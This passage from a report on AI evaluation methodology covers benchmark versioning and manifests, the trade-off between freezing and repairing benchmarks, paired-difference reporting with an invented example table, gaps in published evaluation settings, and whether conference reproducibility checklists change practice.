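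*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, uses a stricter system. Each release has a manifest, a file that lists the exact versions of the tasks, websites, code and system images, along with hashes of the tasks. When the maintainers make corrections, they issue new tags and a new manifest and leave the old ones unchanged. They advise comparing scores only within one release. This advice is safe but can rule out valid comparisons, since a release that repairs one task leaves the other 107 as they were. Readers could use the hashes to find the tasks that two releases share.

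The manifest cannot hold constant everything that affects a score. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own copies of 31 websites to prevent drift, but agents can still search the open web. AI judges determine 11.5% of the total score, and the published list of manifest contents does not mention the judge model. An evaluator should therefore also record the judge model and the date of the run.

MTEB versions its tasks, datasets, models and code separately and records which versions each result used. Correcting the labels in one dataset therefore leaves the results on the others valid. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that some minor releases of the code broke compatibility, which confused users. An evaluator should record the full version number of the code, because "version 1" could refer to several incompatible releases.

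AusClinBench publishes a table of releases with a note on which scores remain comparable. Releases 1.1 and 1.2 changed the scoring of some questions. In release 1.2, Epstein added lists of possible answers to nine questions and reran every model on them, which raised all scores by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Releases 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, so their scores are comparable with those from release 1.2. Readers need the note because a change in the second number of the release doesn't show whether scores are still comparable.

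Adding models can also change old scores. AusClinBench originally excluded questions that no model had answered correctly. Release 1.1 added 15 models, and some of them solved excluded questions, which then counted against the older models. Together with two repaired questions, this changed the old scores by up to about 1.4 points. If a scoring rule depends on the other models in the table, its version record needs to list those models.

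*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in power grids, changes the version label only for results that a revision affects. Its current release is 1.1.0, but results on unchanged splits keep the label 1.0.0. A good scheme for most benchmarks would combine this practice with a manifest of hashes and a note on whether to rerun, regrade or reuse results from each older version.

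### Freezing or repairing a benchmark

Freezing a benchmark keeps old results valid, including those of models that nobody can run any more. It also saves money. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the leaderboard run for Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the run for Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. If every small repair required new runs, only well-funded groups could keep their results up to date. Errors in a benchmark also often leave the ranking of models unchanged, as they did on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

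Repairing faulty tasks matters more as scores rise. If 5 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution, a model that scores 92% has failed eight tasks, five of them because of benchmark errors. At 60%, the same five tasks account for only an eighth of the failures. Errors in the answer key can also change a verdict. The best model in AusClinBench got 127 of 137 questions right, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein's threshold for adequate knowledge was 95%, which lies inside that interval, so the result was undecided. If the key were wrong on two of the questions counted as correct, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the model would fail.

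Terminal-Bench's maintainers prefer continuous repair because building a new benchmark is so difficult and every complex benchmark contains bugs. That argument supports making corrections, but it does not require overwriting the old version. The maintainers can do both:

1. Keep every release available as a frozen snapshot, with a public list of its known errors.
2. Collect corrections and release them together, for example twice a year, unless an error makes the results unusable.
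3. Regrade stored answers where only the scoring has changed.
4. Rerun several anchor models on the old and new snapshots, and publish their results on each task.
5. Label old scores with their snapshot and keep them out of the new ranking until someone reruns or regrades the models.

The maintainers of *OSWorld*, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, did part of this in July 2025. They repaired tasks that users had reported, renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, published new results, and asked users of the latest version to compare their scores with those results.

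When faults make some tasks impossible, anyone with results for each task can remove the faulty tasks from all models' scores without running anything again. However, this loses tasks that a repair would have made useful.

A new paper should normally compare its methods on the latest snapshot. A study of progress over several years may need an old snapshot, because only stored results are available for the older models.

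### A model report

Suppose a team compares two methods for finding faulty functions in unseen projects. The table and paragraph below contain what a reader needs to check the comparison. The numbers are invented.

| Test project | Functions | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 420 | 71 | 66 | +5 |
| Spreadsheet | 310 | 64 | 61 | +3 |
| Chess engine | 150 | 58 | 57 | +1 |
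| Photo editor | 260 | 69 | 63 | +6 |
| Mail program | 380 | 73 | 69 | +4 |
| Database | 510 | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| Compiler | 290 | 55 | 52 | +3 |
| Music player | 180 | 68 | 65 | +3 |
| Average over projects | | 65.0 ± 7.8 | 61.0 ± 7.2 | 4.0 ± 2.4 |

> Both methods are meant for new projects, so in each of eight rounds we trained them on seven projects and tested them on the eighth. We tuned them using only the seven training projects. Scores are balanced accuracy in percent (the average of the success rates on faulty and sound functions), averaged over five seeds. Guessing gives 50. Method A leads by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.4). All intervals use the corrected t-test with one value per project and a test-to-training ratio of 1/7. Doubling the assumed correlation changes the interval for the lead to 0.9 to 7.1. Weighting projects by size gives a lead of 4.5 points. We used version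 2.1.0 of the data (commit 7c1e9a4) and commit 90be3d2 of the harness. The archive contains the split file, image digest, seeds and results for every function. Each method required 40 training runs, taking 124 GPU-hours for A and 48 for B, plus 30 each for tuning.

The intervals for the two methods largely overlap, so a reader who saw only "65.0 ± 7.8" and "61.0 ± 7.2" could wrongly conclude that the comparison was inconclusive. The interval for the paired difference excludes zero, and A scored higher in every project. With the scores for each project, a reader can also try another test or leave out a project that seems unusual.

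Method A used 2.6 times as much computing time for training as method B, which matters for interpreting the results. Someone with a fixed budget might want to know how B performs with larger models or more training, and the team could report that in one more column.

A report should include a score for each possible use of a method. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of malicious add-ons for AI agents. The best text-based detector had an average F1 over the two classes of 0.932 on a random split, 0.916 on a split that kept similar malicious add-ons together, and 0.665 on add-ons from unseen sources. On the unseen sources, it caught 95.6% of the malicious add-ons but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A company that saw only the random-split score would expect far fewer false alarms.

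For a finished model that the evaluator cannot retrain, the report should replace the training details with the number of attempts per item, the prompt, the settings and the cost of running the model. It should also state which sources of random variation the interval includes. Oelhaf and colleagues do this for their averages over five seeds, explaining that the intervals cover variation in training but not variation across other fault events, operating conditions or grids.

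### What incomplete reports hide

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that collects published scores and shows what information is missing. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. When two reports give scores for the same model and metric, the system flags any difference of more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It also lists the settings that differ, such as temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt.

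Of the 181 cases the system found in which several organizations had reported scores on the same metric, 94 (52%) exceeded the threshold. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% did, so the share depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. Because 98.2% of pairs had only one reporter, the absence of a flag usually means that nobody has checked the score.

Readers often cannot find out why two scores differ. In the collected records, 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The maximum answer length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported results, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers but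 not in these records.

The 5% threshold is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it is not a significance test. Suppose two organizations each run the same model once on the same 100 questions, and its chances of answering them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example. The run-to-run variance is then 1/6 per question, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1/6}{100}} = 0.058,$$

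or 5.8 points. The two scores would differ by more than 5 points about 39% of the time by chance alone. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.58 points, so a difference of 4 points would be almost seven standard errors and still get no flag. A better rule would compare the difference with its standard error, but that requires the number of items and runs, which many reports omit.

### Whether checklists change practice

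Many conferences ask authors to complete a checklist about their experiments. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They looked for seven kinds of information, including code, data, splits, hardware and software versions. The share of experimental papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% had all seven in 2024. Not every paper needs all seven, so papers that lack some may still be reproducible.

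Most of the improvement does not seem to come from checklists. The table compares the yearly change, in percentage points, in the share of papers that described their splits and hardware, before and after each conference introduced its checklist. ICLR introduced only an optional statement.

| Conference | Year introduced | Splits, before | Splits, after | Hardware, before | Hardware, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
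| NeurIPS | 2019 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +11.7 |
| AAAI | 2021 | +5.1 | −3.2 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | +3.9 | −2.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| ICLR | 2022 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| ICML | 2023 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +7.4 |

Hardware reporting grew faster at all five conferences after the change, and the jump at NeurIPS is large enough that the checklist could plausibly have contributed to it. Reporting of splits declined at four of the five, possibly because more papers now test models that are already trained and have no training split to describe. The trends cannot establish whether the checklist had an effect, because authors choose where to submit and some of the periods after the change are very short (only two years for ICML).

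Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate relies on an earlier study that reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data and 5 of 15 with only open data. The 95% Wilson intervals for those rates are 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, so the estimate is rough. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that most research on checklists measures how well papers report their methods, not whether anyone can reproduce the results.

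Completed checklists are not always informative. The checklist for EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, includes questions about splits, package versions and whether a score comes from a single run or an average. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the public checklists of 3,214 papers. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9% of their explanations were empty or too brief to be useful. In 6% of the checklists, some answers contradicted others. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the underlying weakness is self-reporting, because conferences do not verify the information they ask for.

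*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how one conference has tried checking what authors report. For every table or figure of results in the main text, authors fill in a row specifying how to run the code that produces it, how closely a new run should match, and how much of the result the submitted files can reproduce. An AI agent then checks the code and data and drafts requests for repairs, which a human reviewer must approve before the authors receive them. Such an audit can reveal a missing split file or a wrong version, but a result can pass even if its split does not match the intended use.
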